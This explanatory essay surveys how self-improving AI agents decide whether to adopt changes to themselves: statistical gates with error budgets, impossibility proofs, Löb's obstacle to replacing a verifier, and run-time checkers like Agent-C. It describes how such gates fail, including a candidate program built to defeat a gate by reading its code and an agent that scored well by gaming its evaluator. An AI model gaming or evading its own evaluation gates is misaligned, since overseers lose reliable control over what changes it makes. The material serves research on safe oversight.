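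The more changes an agent considers, the more it adopts by mistake. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied agents built on small Qwen models. In each round, a separate LLM proposed a change to the agent's prompt, and the agent kept any change that scored higher on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of those changes brought no improvement on a separate set of 120 questions.

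ZayxShawn replaces this rule with a kind of betting game. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions, and the gate ignores any question that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on the candidate each time:

- If only the candidate is right, the stake grows by half.
- If only the incumbent is right, the stake shrinks by half.
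- If the stake reaches 20, the gate adopts the candidate.

Eight wins in a row are enough to bring the stake above 20, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The test is "anytime-valid", which means that the gate can check the stake after every question and stop at any point without raising that limit. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check adds another chance of a false positive.

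With this rule, the agents adopted almost nothing when there was nothing to gain. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, the agents found it in every run. But the 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that proposes 100 worthless changes may adopt five of them on average. The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of using the same 40 questions to produce the next proposal.

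### A lifetime budget for mistakes

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets one limit for all the changes an agent will ever propose. Like the original Gödel machine, its Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) requires evidence before each change, but it accepts a statistical test instead of a proof. The test checks only whether the candidate beats the incumbent on a chosen score, not whether switching now is better than searching further.

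For each candidate, the gate works as follows:

1. The agent proposes changes, tries them on development tasks and picks one.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test. If the change is a new way of training a model, testing one model trained that way certifies only that model.
3. It reserves part of the error budget and records this permanently, before it sees any results.
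4. It runs both versions on the same fresh tasks and adopts the candidate only if the test passes. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
5. It records the outcome. A failed or interrupted attempt still uses up its share of the budget, and restarting the system doesn't restore it.

Let U(s) be the true average score of version s on tasks from a fixed distribution, with each score between 0 and 1. At attempt k, the incumbent is sₖ, the candidate is cₖ, and the true gain is

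μₖ = U(cₖ) − U(sₖ).

Adopting the candidate is a mistake if μₖ is zero or negative. Let δ be the total error budget and αₖ the share reserved for attempt k. The theorem makes two assumptions. Whatever happened earlier, a candidate with no true gain must pass its test with probability at most αₖ. The gate must also fix αₖ before the test begins, and all the shares together must never exceed δ. Then

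P(the gate ever adopts a candidate with no true gain) ≤ δ.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Once the gate has frozen both versions, the true gain is either positive or not, even though nobody knows which. If it is positive, adopting the candidate isn't a mistake. If it isn't, the candidate passes with probability at most αₖ. So, given any history, the chance of a mistake at attempt k is at most αₖ.
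2. Averaging over all possible histories, the chance of a mistake at attempt k is at most E[αₖ].
3. The chance of at least one mistake is no greater than the sum of the chances for each attempt, and that sum is at most E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent. This matters because a self-modifying agent bases each proposal on what happened to earlier ones.

If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks stay the same, and the agent changes only when the gate adopts a candidate, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's true average score never falls. The score may never rise, though, because a gate that rejects every candidate also satisfies the theorem.

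The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that the test is valid for each new candidate. This assumption fails if the agent has already seen the test tasks, or if someone keeps adding tasks to an ordinary test until the candidate passes. The gate can draw tasks at random from the same fixed pool each time, but then U is the average score on that pool, and the agent may gradually improve on the pool without improving elsewhere. The scores also have to be accurate, and an LLM judge might systematically favour the candidate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares such a judge with a reference evaluation and lowers the estimated gain accordingly, but it tests this correction only in simulation.

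### What the evidence costs

To spread a total budget of 0.05 over any number of attempts, the gate can reserve

αₖ = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. The shares add up to 0.05 because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all the terms cancel except the first.

Wu and colleagues calculate how many tasks are enough for a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. To detect a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β, it is enough that

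n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

Suppose the true gain is 5 percentage points and the developers want an 80% chance of detecting it. Then 2/μ² is 800 and √ln(1/β) is about 1.269:

- First attempt: 800 × (1.921 + 1.269)² ≈ 8,140 tasks.
- Tenth attempt: 800 × (2.774 + 1.269)² ≈ 13,080 tasks.

Both versions have to run on every task, and ten such attempts would take about 113,000 tasks in total. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 problems, and DafnyBench has about 760 programs. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of tasks needed.

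These figures are sufficient for one cautious test, but other tests can need far fewer tasks. The cautious test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, where the two versions disagree on almost every task. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues use a test that counts only the tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. If the candidate alone solves 7% of tasks and the incumbent alone solves 2%, the gain is still 5 points, but by a standard approximation this test needs only about 300 tasks at the first attempt. If the versions disagree on 30% of tasks and the gain is the same, it needs about 950. LLM agents vary from run to run, so even two identical versions will disagree on some tasks, which increases the number of tasks needed.

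A benchmark of 500 problems could therefore support one such comparison in a favourable case, but few unused problems would remain for the next candidate.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

The main experiment used a small numerical program that estimates integrals. Each proposed change altered how finely the program divides the range of integration, and the score was the share of 36 integrals that it got right to within a set tolerance. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 trajectories, each with 40 proposals. Apart from a policy that rejected everything, every policy first screened each proposal on eight randomly chosen integrals. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, the results were:

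| Policy | Trajectories with a non-improving adoption | Final score | Paired evaluations per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever passes screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Also test each candidate at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also test within the lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Screening alone led to a harmful change in all of those 76.5% of trajectories, yet the average final score was only about two points lower. Testing each candidate at the 5% level worked as well as the lifetime budget and used slightly fewer resources. At a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴, screening alone led to no mistakes, and all three policies that adopted changes finished at 61.0%, so the extra testing had no benefit.

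In a second simulation, with randomly generated gains and losses, the two testing policies did produce different results. Agents adopted at least one change that was not an improvement in 0.15–0.20% of trajectories with the lifetime budget, and in 3.35–3.95% when each candidate faced a 5% test. Nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were useless changes, not harmful ones. The budget also reduced the number of good changes adopted. In one setting where the larger gains were 0.10, agents adopted 0.32 useful changes per trajectory with the budget, compared with 1.30 with the separate tests. If developers can easily undo a useless change, testing each candidate at the 5% level looks like the better policy.

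Wu and colleagues also tried the full procedure on an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, they trained three versions with different learning rates and picked the best on development images. The gate then compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool:

| Round | Gain on development images | Gain in the gate's test | Decision |
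|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.69 points | 11.95 points | Adopt |
| 2 | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | Keep the incumbent |

On 12,804 images not used in either decision, the adopted version scored 77.4%, up from 65.4%, and the rejected version scored only 0.04 percentage points higher than the adopted one. Each test took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. Testing was easy because labelled photographs are plentiful and a classifier processes them quickly. Software bugs to test on are scarcer, and coding agents take longer to work through them. Two decisions are too few to show how often the gate makes mistakes.

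In the same paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count an earlier result on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, as a certified improvement. The change had shown an average gain of 2.35 points over 25 paired training runs, and a figure had marked it as accepted, but a lower bound on the true gain was about −80 points.

### SEA's certificates

Sengupta's system, SEA, builds on the SGM gate. It keeps the lifetime budget and uses an anytime-valid lower bound on the gain, so the gate can check the results as they arrive. It also tries to allow for the possibility that a change to the agent alters the situations the agent meets. It adopts a candidate if

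(lower bound on the gain) − ε · W ≥ −tolerance.

W measures how far the candidate's reward distribution differs from the incumbent's, and ε is meant to measure how strongly changes to the agent affect its surroundings.

This correction is hard to justify. The designer has to assume a value for ε, because the system can't estimate it with any guarantee while it runs. W depends on the rewards and only indirectly on the mix of tasks. If each task is either passed or failed, W equals the change in the success rate, so an ε of 0.5 would subtract half of any measured gain even if the tasks hadn't changed. The tolerance also lets the gate adopt slightly worse versions, so small losses can accumulate.

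Each statistical component has a published guarantee, but Sengupta acknowledges that the combination is only conjectured to be safe for an agent that generates its own proposals and changes its own environment.

The experiments provide little evidence about the gate either. One round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the rest of the system, so Sengupta switched it off in the full runs. When Sengupta tested the gate alone, it accepted no changes, and this was the run that solved 36 problems. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 34 problems against the control's 29. That lead of five is smaller than the difference of seven between two runs of effectively the same agent.

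### Protecting tasks that already work

An agent can improve on average and still fail at tasks it used to do well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures gains on tasks the current agent fails separately from changes on tasks it already handles.

Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of tasks and the candidate fixes a quarter of those, which adds 10 points to the overall success rate. On the other 60%, the gate allows an average change of at most 10%. If all of that change were for the worse, it would lower the overall rate by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, leaving a gain of at least 4 points. The gate then subtracts an allowance for measurement error and adopts the candidate only if the result is still positive. If the chances of error at each step add up to no more than a set limit, these guaranteed gains accumulate over successive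 versions.

The rule becomes unusable as the agent improves. If the incumbent fails only 5% of tasks, even a perfect candidate can gain only 5 points, but the change the rule allows on the other 95% could lose 9.5 points. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of the largest loss allowed. It can approve improvements that the original rule can't, but as the remaining gains shrink, detecting them takes more and more runs.

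In a test on DS-1000, a set of data science coding problems, the gate had 48 validation tasks for each decision and adopted 2 of 288 proposed outputs. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each method of generating changes appeared to meet the target. For one output that the gate had rejected, further runs supported a true gain of at least 5.6 points on those separate tasks. Its estimated benefit at the gate was large, but 48 tasks were too few to establish one.

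The target was lenient, requiring a gain of at least 5 points from previously failed tasks but allowing an average change of 50% on the others. With those numbers, the theory guarantees an overall gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many good changes a gate can miss than of how well it blocks bad ones.

### When the agent's tasks change

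A measured gain, unlike a proof, depends on the mix of tasks, and adopting a change can alter that mix. For example, if a coding agent becomes good at database migrations, developers may send it more of them, including harder ones than it was tested on.

To allow for a change in the mix of tasks, Cai and colleagues also subtract the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of tasks that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. With a guaranteed gain of 4 points, the candidate is still at least 1 point better if up to 3% of the tasks change. If 5% might change, the gain is no longer guaranteed, though the candidate may still be better.

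The gate needs a limit on this shift before it adopts the candidate, but data on how users respond arrive only afterwards. Cai and colleagues don't provide a general way to get one in advance. Developers could first release the candidate to a small group of users and measure how their requests change, though other users might respond differently.

The gate also needs new reference data after each adoption. The old records show which tasks the previous version failed, and the gate has already used them to choose its successor. New records from the agent's current work let the gate compare the next proposed change with the current version on the tasks the agent now receives.

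## What automatic approval cannot guarantee

The gates described so far can accept a change that is not an improvement or reject one that is. A simple gate would have adopted Sengupta's unchanged agent because it happened to solve seven more problems than the control. The gate in the DS-1000 test rejected an output that was probably a real improvement. More test cases make both mistakes rarer. But in October, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automatic gate can avoid both mistakes for every possible change, however much data and computing power it has.

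In this setup, the incumbent p and the candidate q are programs. J(p) is the true score of p, which may be impossible to compute. V(p, q) is the gate's verdict, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The gate can be a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer, as long as it always finishes.

- A gate is sound if, for all p and q, V(p, q) = 1 ⇒ J(q) > J(p).
- A gate is complete if, for all p and q, J(q) > J(p) ⇒ V(p, q) = 1.

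A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects every change is sound and one that accepts every change is complete.

### A candidate that defies the gate

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and returns 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The incumbent always returns 0, so its score is 0. The candidate is this program:

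```python
def candidate(x):
    if gate(incumbent, my_source()):
        return 0        # accepted, so fail
    return 1            # rejected, so succeed
```

The function `my_source()` returns the candidate's own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can use its own source code in this way. The candidate also contains a copy of the gate, so it can compute the gate's verdict on that text.

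1. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate returns 0. It is no better than the incumbent, so the gate isn't sound.
2. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate returns 1. It is better than the incumbent, so the gate isn't complete.

The gate always finishes, so one of these must happen. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. The share of bugs an agent would fix is one such score.

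This candidate is only loosely comparable to an agent that games its evaluator, though Moser and colleagues describe it as the formal counterpart of one. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine scored well despite being a bad version, whereas this candidate is bad only if the gate accepts it. A cautious gate can reject it and lose only one odd improvement, so the theorem doesn't force a gate to let anything harmful through.

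### Rice's theorem, and gates that search or flip coins

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, such as ever deleting a file, no procedure can always finish and correctly decide whether any given program has it. "Scores higher than this incumbent" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds a specific candidate on which a given gate fails, and the same construction works against other designs.

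For example, a gate might only have to find one improvement in a list of candidates, if there is one, and might even be able to read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues defeat this kind of gate with a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all copies of the incumbent. When q runs, it computes which entry the gate would pick from this list, then returns 0 if the gate would pick q and 1 otherwise. If the gate picks q, q returns 0 and is no improvement. A copy of the incumbent is no improvement either. If the gate picks nothing, q returns 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

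Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the right verdict on every pair of programs with probability at least two-thirds. A deterministic program could then go through every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which can't exist.

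Hiding the gate's code would stop an agent from writing the defiant candidate, because the candidate contains that code. It wouldn't restore the guarantee, because the candidate would still exist even if no one could find it. The agent may also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts, just as it can learn about hidden tests from its scores. The theorem covers only programs that always finish, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, and it doesn't show whether people make fewer mistakes.

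### What time limits restore

The proof depends on a score that counts what a program does after any length of time. Suppose instead that the designers care only whether a program returns 1 within T steps, and that the agent submits at most B candidates. The gate can then run the incumbent and each candidate for up to T steps and pick the first candidate that scores higher. If the gate also limits the time for generating each candidate, this procedure always finishes. It picks a candidate that beats the incumbent on the bounded score if the agent submits one, and otherwise picks none. Moser and colleagues formalised this theorem in Lean, along with the two impossibility theorems for ordinary gates and searches.

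The defiant candidate fails under these rules. To find out the verdict, it has to run the gate, which would run the candidate for up to T steps. The candidate therefore can't finish within T steps, so it scores 0 and the gate is right to reject it. The limits can differ between decisions, as long as the gate can calculate each one in advance. For instance, it could allow more time for larger programs.

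Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that interact with an environment, but only if there are finitely many actions and observations, the gate can compute the exact probability of every response, and the agent has a time limit at each step. Nobody can compute exact probabilities for what human users will do, so gates for deployed agents have to rely on samples, as the statistical gates do.

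### How a rising score can hide a loss

These guarantees are about the bounded score, but the true score can move in the opposite direction. Consider a benchmark of ten bugs, with a time limit of ten minutes per bug. The original agent fixes all ten but takes eleven minutes over each, so it scores 0. Every new version speeds up one fix enough to meet the limit, and loses the ability to fix another bug at all:

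| Version | Fixed within the limit | Fixed too slowly | Not fixed | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes because each one raises the benchmark score. After the fifth, the agent can fix half as many bugs as it could at the start. The numbers follow a general construction by Moser and colleagues with n tasks, in which version i has a benchmark score of i and a true score of n − i. None of these versions consults the gate or tries to fool it, so blocking the defiant candidate doesn't prevent this kind of drift.

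A statistical test wouldn't catch the problem either, because the gains in the benchmark score are real. Cai and colleagues' protection for tasks that already work also wouldn't catch it if the gate measured those tasks with the same time limit, because the original agent fails every task under that limit and so has no working tasks to protect.

The example is artificial, but benchmarks miss other things besides slow successes. An agent could improve at Python, which its benchmark covers, while getting worse at a language the benchmark doesn't include.

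Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally evaluating the agent with a longer time limit. At 20 minutes per bug, the original agent would score 10 and version 5 would score 5. It would make sense to compare each new version with the last one that passed a long evaluation, because each version fixes only one fewer bug than the version before it, and that difference might look like noise. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the losses could grow if the agent adapted to the schedule of long evaluations.

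### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

A gate can stay sound, though not complete, by accepting a change only with a proof, in a fixed and sound proof system, that the change is an improvement. The Gödel machine works this way. Such a gate would reject the defiant candidate. If it accepted a proof that the candidate is an improvement, the candidate would return 0 and the proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen in a sound system. Because the gate rejects it, the candidate returns 1 and is an improvement. A proof of that can exist, but only one that this gate doesn't accept, such as one longer than the gate's limit.

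The price is that the gate misses infinitely many real improvements. The reason takes four steps, using the same simple score as before:

1. A program could list every pair (p, q) that the gate can accept, by going through all possible proofs in order of length.
2. Suppose the gate missed only a finite number of improvements. Adding those by hand would give a list of every improvement there is.
3. Let q be a program that immediately returns 1. The pair (p, q) is on the list exactly when p does not return 1, which includes the case where p runs forever.
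4. To find out whether any given program p returns 1, one could run p and generate the list at the same time. Eventually either p would return 1 or the pair (p, q) would appear. But Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that settles this for every program.

With this score, a reasonably strong proof system can work through both programs' runs to prove any improvement over an incumbent that stops. Every improvement it can never prove involves an incumbent that runs forever on the test input. Replacing such a program doesn't require a proof, so this limit is less serious than it sounds.

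Requiring proof of everything has the same practical limits as the Gödel machine. Some proofs take too long to find, and nobody has axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a change. Requiring proof only of the hard constraints is therefore more practical for coding agents.

### Why verifiers still work

Rice's theorem applies to a single procedure that has to give the right answer for every program. A verifier doesn't have to do that. It can prove that the corrected `largest` function always returns the largest number, even though it would fail on many other programs. SEVerA also has some control over which programs it verifies, since its planner can replace a program that has no proof.

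The check inside a guarded call can be both sound and complete because it examines one finished answer to one input and doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a neat example of how much a restriction can help. A learner has to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher about whole numbers. It knows that the rule picks some of a number's last three binary digits and answers "yes" if an odd number of them are 1s. Suppose the rule picks the last two digits, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6:

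| Number | In binary | Last two digits (the true rule) | Third digit from the right (another rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | No | No |
| 5 | 101 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 001 | Yes | No |

The first three answers fit both rules. The question about 6 was redundant, because under any permitted rule its answer follows from the answers for 3 and 5. In Lu's design, a protected guard rejects redundant questions. If the learner's program doesn't offer a useful one, the guard takes one from the designer's list, such as the question about 1. Once the learner has the answers for 3, 5 and 1, only one rule fits, so it knows the answer for every whole number.

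The program that chooses the questions can rewrite itself freely without affecting the guarantee. But the guarantee requires knowing in advance which rules are possible, and Lu proves that no general procedure can work out this kind of information from arbitrary code. Somebody has to supply it, or write the code in a form that makes it easy to prove.

### An agent that replaces its own verifier

So far the verifier has stayed the same. Suppose an agent wants to replace it with a faster one. The current verifier accepts a change only with a proof in some formal system S, and the new verifier would use S too. Before handing over, the agent wants to prove in S that the new verifier will never approve a harmful change. For each statement A of the form "this future change is safe", it therefore needs to know that

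if S proves A, then A is true.

Anyone who trusts S will find this obvious. But the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if S includes ordinary arithmetic, it can prove this sentence only when it can already prove A. One way to see why starts from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A is true".
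2. Let T be S with the extra axiom "A is false". Then T proves that S doesn't prove A.
3. If S doesn't prove A, adding "A is false" to S can't cause a contradiction. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves that T is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T must then be inconsistent. So "A is false" contradicts S, which means that S proves A.

Suppose some future change would delete users' files. The statement "this change is safe" is then false, so S can't prove it if S is sound. By Löb's theorem, S also can't prove "if S proves that this change is safe, then it is safe". The agent therefore can't prove in advance that every approval by the new verifier will be correct.

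Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for AI in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent builds successors that keep its standards. If the agent acts only on what it can prove, it can't in general approve a successor that reasons as strongly as itself, but it can approve a weaker one. For example, an agent whose system is S plus the axiom "whatever S proves is true" can approve a successor that uses S alone. That successor lacks the axiom, so it can't approve another agent that uses S. If each generation gives up an axiom, the chain of approvals eventually ends.

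Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows that the same problem affects even a simple assistant. Suppose an agent builds an assistant that reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent can't conclude that A is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

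Limiting proof length doesn't remove the obstacle by itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

The obstacle limits what the agent can prove, but the new verifier may still work perfectly well. The agent may even be able to prove that the new verifier accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. An engineer who trusts S would then have good reason to approve the replacement, but that trust comes from outside S.

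### Proposed ways round Löb's theorem

Weaver first considers changing the rule for acting so that the agent may act on "S proves A" whenever it may act on A. This solves the problem of the assistant's report, but not some related problems. The agent might prove that S proves A(n) for each number n, but be unable to prove that A(n) holds for all n.

Weaver's solution is to call a statement "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In the extended system, A implies that A is assertible, but the system can't infer A from the fact that A is assertible. It can then prove that all its theorems are assertible without violating Löb's theorem, and the agent is allowed to act on anything assertible. This works well for an assistant that only proves theorems.

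A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve, because the agent has to approve all of the successor's future decisions at once. Weaver's construction requires layers of assertibility (A is assertible, it is assertible that A is assertible, and so on), and each successor has one fewer layer than the agent before it. The numbers of layers have no definite values, so they can keep decreasing without end. Weaver admits that this is "nonstandard" and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

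Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, use stronger axioms instead. In the HOL4 theorem prover, they implement the principle that whatever the prover's logic proves is true, and they justify it by assuming the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite size so great that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. The inner proof system can't use that assumption again, so it can't justify the same trust in a further successor. To cover systems that repeatedly replace themselves, including the part that does the replacing, their method needs an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. The method has working code, but its users have to trust much stronger axioms than ordinary software verification requires.

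Another option is to weaken the agent's logic of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops the principle that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Without this principle, Löb's theorem no longer follows. This seems unlikely to help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of an ordinary proof system. If such a system proves a statement, it can also prove that it does so, and the designer can't remove this ability.

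Other researchers replace proof with probability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a framework in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities while avoiding many classical paradoxes of self-reference. This result was about defining truth but didn't provide a procedure for approving successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results about when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

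*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a program that estimates quantities from informal arguments might be able to trust itself, because it can revise its estimates later. That seems plausible, but if a gate for hard constraints relied on such estimates, the constraints would no longer be backed by proof, and an estimate that a change is safe could turn out to be wrong.

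### Designs that avoid the problem

Engineers can avoid Löb's obstacle by keeping the verifier fixed, an option Weaver also mentions. If the second agent is only allowed to prove theorems, the first can check its work. A similar restriction on a self-modifying agent could limit which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

This restriction limits the agent less than it might seem to, because finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs. The agent can rewrite its proof search any number of times, provided that the same small checker examines every result. Li and colleagues' Lean proof agents work this way. Checking is usually much faster than searching, so the line-by-line check that looks absurd in Weaver's example is often practical.

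A fixed checker can even check changes to some of the gate's rules. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. A program at one level can propose a change to the interpreter that runs it, along with a Lean proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change lets a number be used as a function, so that `(2 3 4)` returns 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still returns 3. The gate rejects a change that doubles every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would then return 6. The gate's own policy can change only if the gate one level up approves. None of these changes can alter the trusted proof checker, so the system never has to prove that Lean is sound. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't work together.

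The results affect the main designs as follows:

| Design | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic gate that accepts every real improvement to arbitrary code and nothing else | None | Impossible |
| A gate that accepts any higher score on a benchmark with time limits | The gate in the ten-bug example | The gate can be exactly right about the benchmark score while the true score falls |
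| A fixed verifier for the hard constraints | SEVerA, the Lean proof agents | Sound if the trusted layer is correct, but it rejects some good programs; Löb's obstacle doesn't arise |
| An agent that replaces its verifier on the strength of its own proofs | A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher | Löb's obstacle arises if the agent has to trust proofs it hasn't seen |
| A verifier that only people can replace | L3M's approval procedure, if applied to a verifier | Neither theorem applies, but the result depends on the people's judgement |

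For most coding agents, it is sensible to use the third design for hard constraints and tests for the score, and to leave replacing the verifier to people. If the agent develops a faster verifier, the developers can first use it as a search tool that must output full proofs for the old verifier to check. The agent then gets most of the benefit of faster search, and nobody has to trust the new verifier yet.

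## Responding when a violation gets through

Even with a fixed verifier and a careful gate, an agent in use may do something its designers meant to forbid. The right repair depends on how the violation got through. For example, the designers need to add a clause if nobody wrote the rule down, or correct the verifier if it is faulty.

### Finding the cause

Developers should first save the input x, the output y, the exact version of the agent that ran and the log of its actions. They can then evaluate the precondition Φ and the postcondition Ψ on that case, by hand or with a different checker from the one that approved it.

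| Cause | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clause | The output satisfies Ψ but is plainly wrong | Add a general clause and recheck every version |
| False assumption | The input breaks Φ, or an axiom or library contract is false for the recorded values | Correct the assumption and redo every proof that used it |
| Faulty checker | The checker accepts an output that breaks Ψ, or a proof that another checker rejects | Repair the checker and recheck everything it approved |
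| Code outside the proof | The fault is in a wrapper, parser, compiler or runtime | Fix that code, then prove it or isolate it |
| A rule that was only tested | The output breaks Ψ, and no proof or run-time check covered the rule | Add a proof or a run-time check |

In the last case, the violation doesn't contradict the earlier clean tests, which only limited how often the rule was likely to fail.

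The verified compression library lean-zip had faults outside its proofs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* reports that 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a denial-of-service flaw in lean-zip's unverified archive parser. Further proofs about compression would not have fixed either. A specification or proof can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) reports two bugs in the mathematical specification of libcrux, a verified cryptography library, and one in a correctness proof, though Symbolic Software is a rival of the library's developers.

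Developers can look for clauses missing from a specification by making small changes to the code. If a changed version still verifies but fails the tests, the specification has a gap (*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026). *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) addresses a more basic fault, a Dafny method that verifies because it has no postcondition to prove. It proposes rejecting any method without a postcondition that refers to the separate specification. This filter is useful, but it doesn't show whether the specification is right.

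A second proof checker helps, but its agreement doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid. In July 2026, someone published a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's own checker and an independent one accepted it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. After such a bug is fixed, developers have to recheck all earlier approvals, because any of them might depend on it.

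Compilers are another weak point. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that if a verifying compiler silently produces the wrong code, the guarantee proved for the source no longer holds for the running program, and neither the proof nor a code review will reveal the error. SEVerA's translation from Dafny into Python carries this risk.

### Checking each action as it happens

A run-time check can block further violations while developers look for the cause, and it works on versions that have no proof. Agent-C, whose checker SEVerA uses for its customer service agents, is one example.

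Its policy language has five basic forms. `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. Rules can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls and the current state of the tools. For example, a rule that requires an identity check before an order is opened can also require that the customer owns the order, so that a customer can't log in and then read someone else's.

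When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads any tool state that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls.
3. It translates the record and the rules into logic and asks a solver whether some continuation of this record would satisfy every rule.
4. If the solver finds that one exists, the tool runs. If it finds that none exists, or gives no answer in time, Agent-C refuses the call.

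After rejecting a call, Agent-C makes the model try again. With an open model, it discards the text of the rejected call and generates a new call from that point, but with a closed model it has to resend the whole prompt. If the model runs out of attempts, no real tool runs, and Agent-C records an error message that the model will see at its next step.

The question in step 3 allows for rules about what the agent must do later. Under "close every file you open", the agent may open a file because it can still close it later. If the model tries to finish with the file open, the run ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules. A run that ends in an error or crashes may still leave the file open, so Agent-C enforces prohibitions more firmly than obligations.

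They tested it on simulated customer service tasks, where success means completing the task within the rules. Agent-C's compliance was 100% in every row:

| Model and tasks | Compliance without Agent-C | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
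| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

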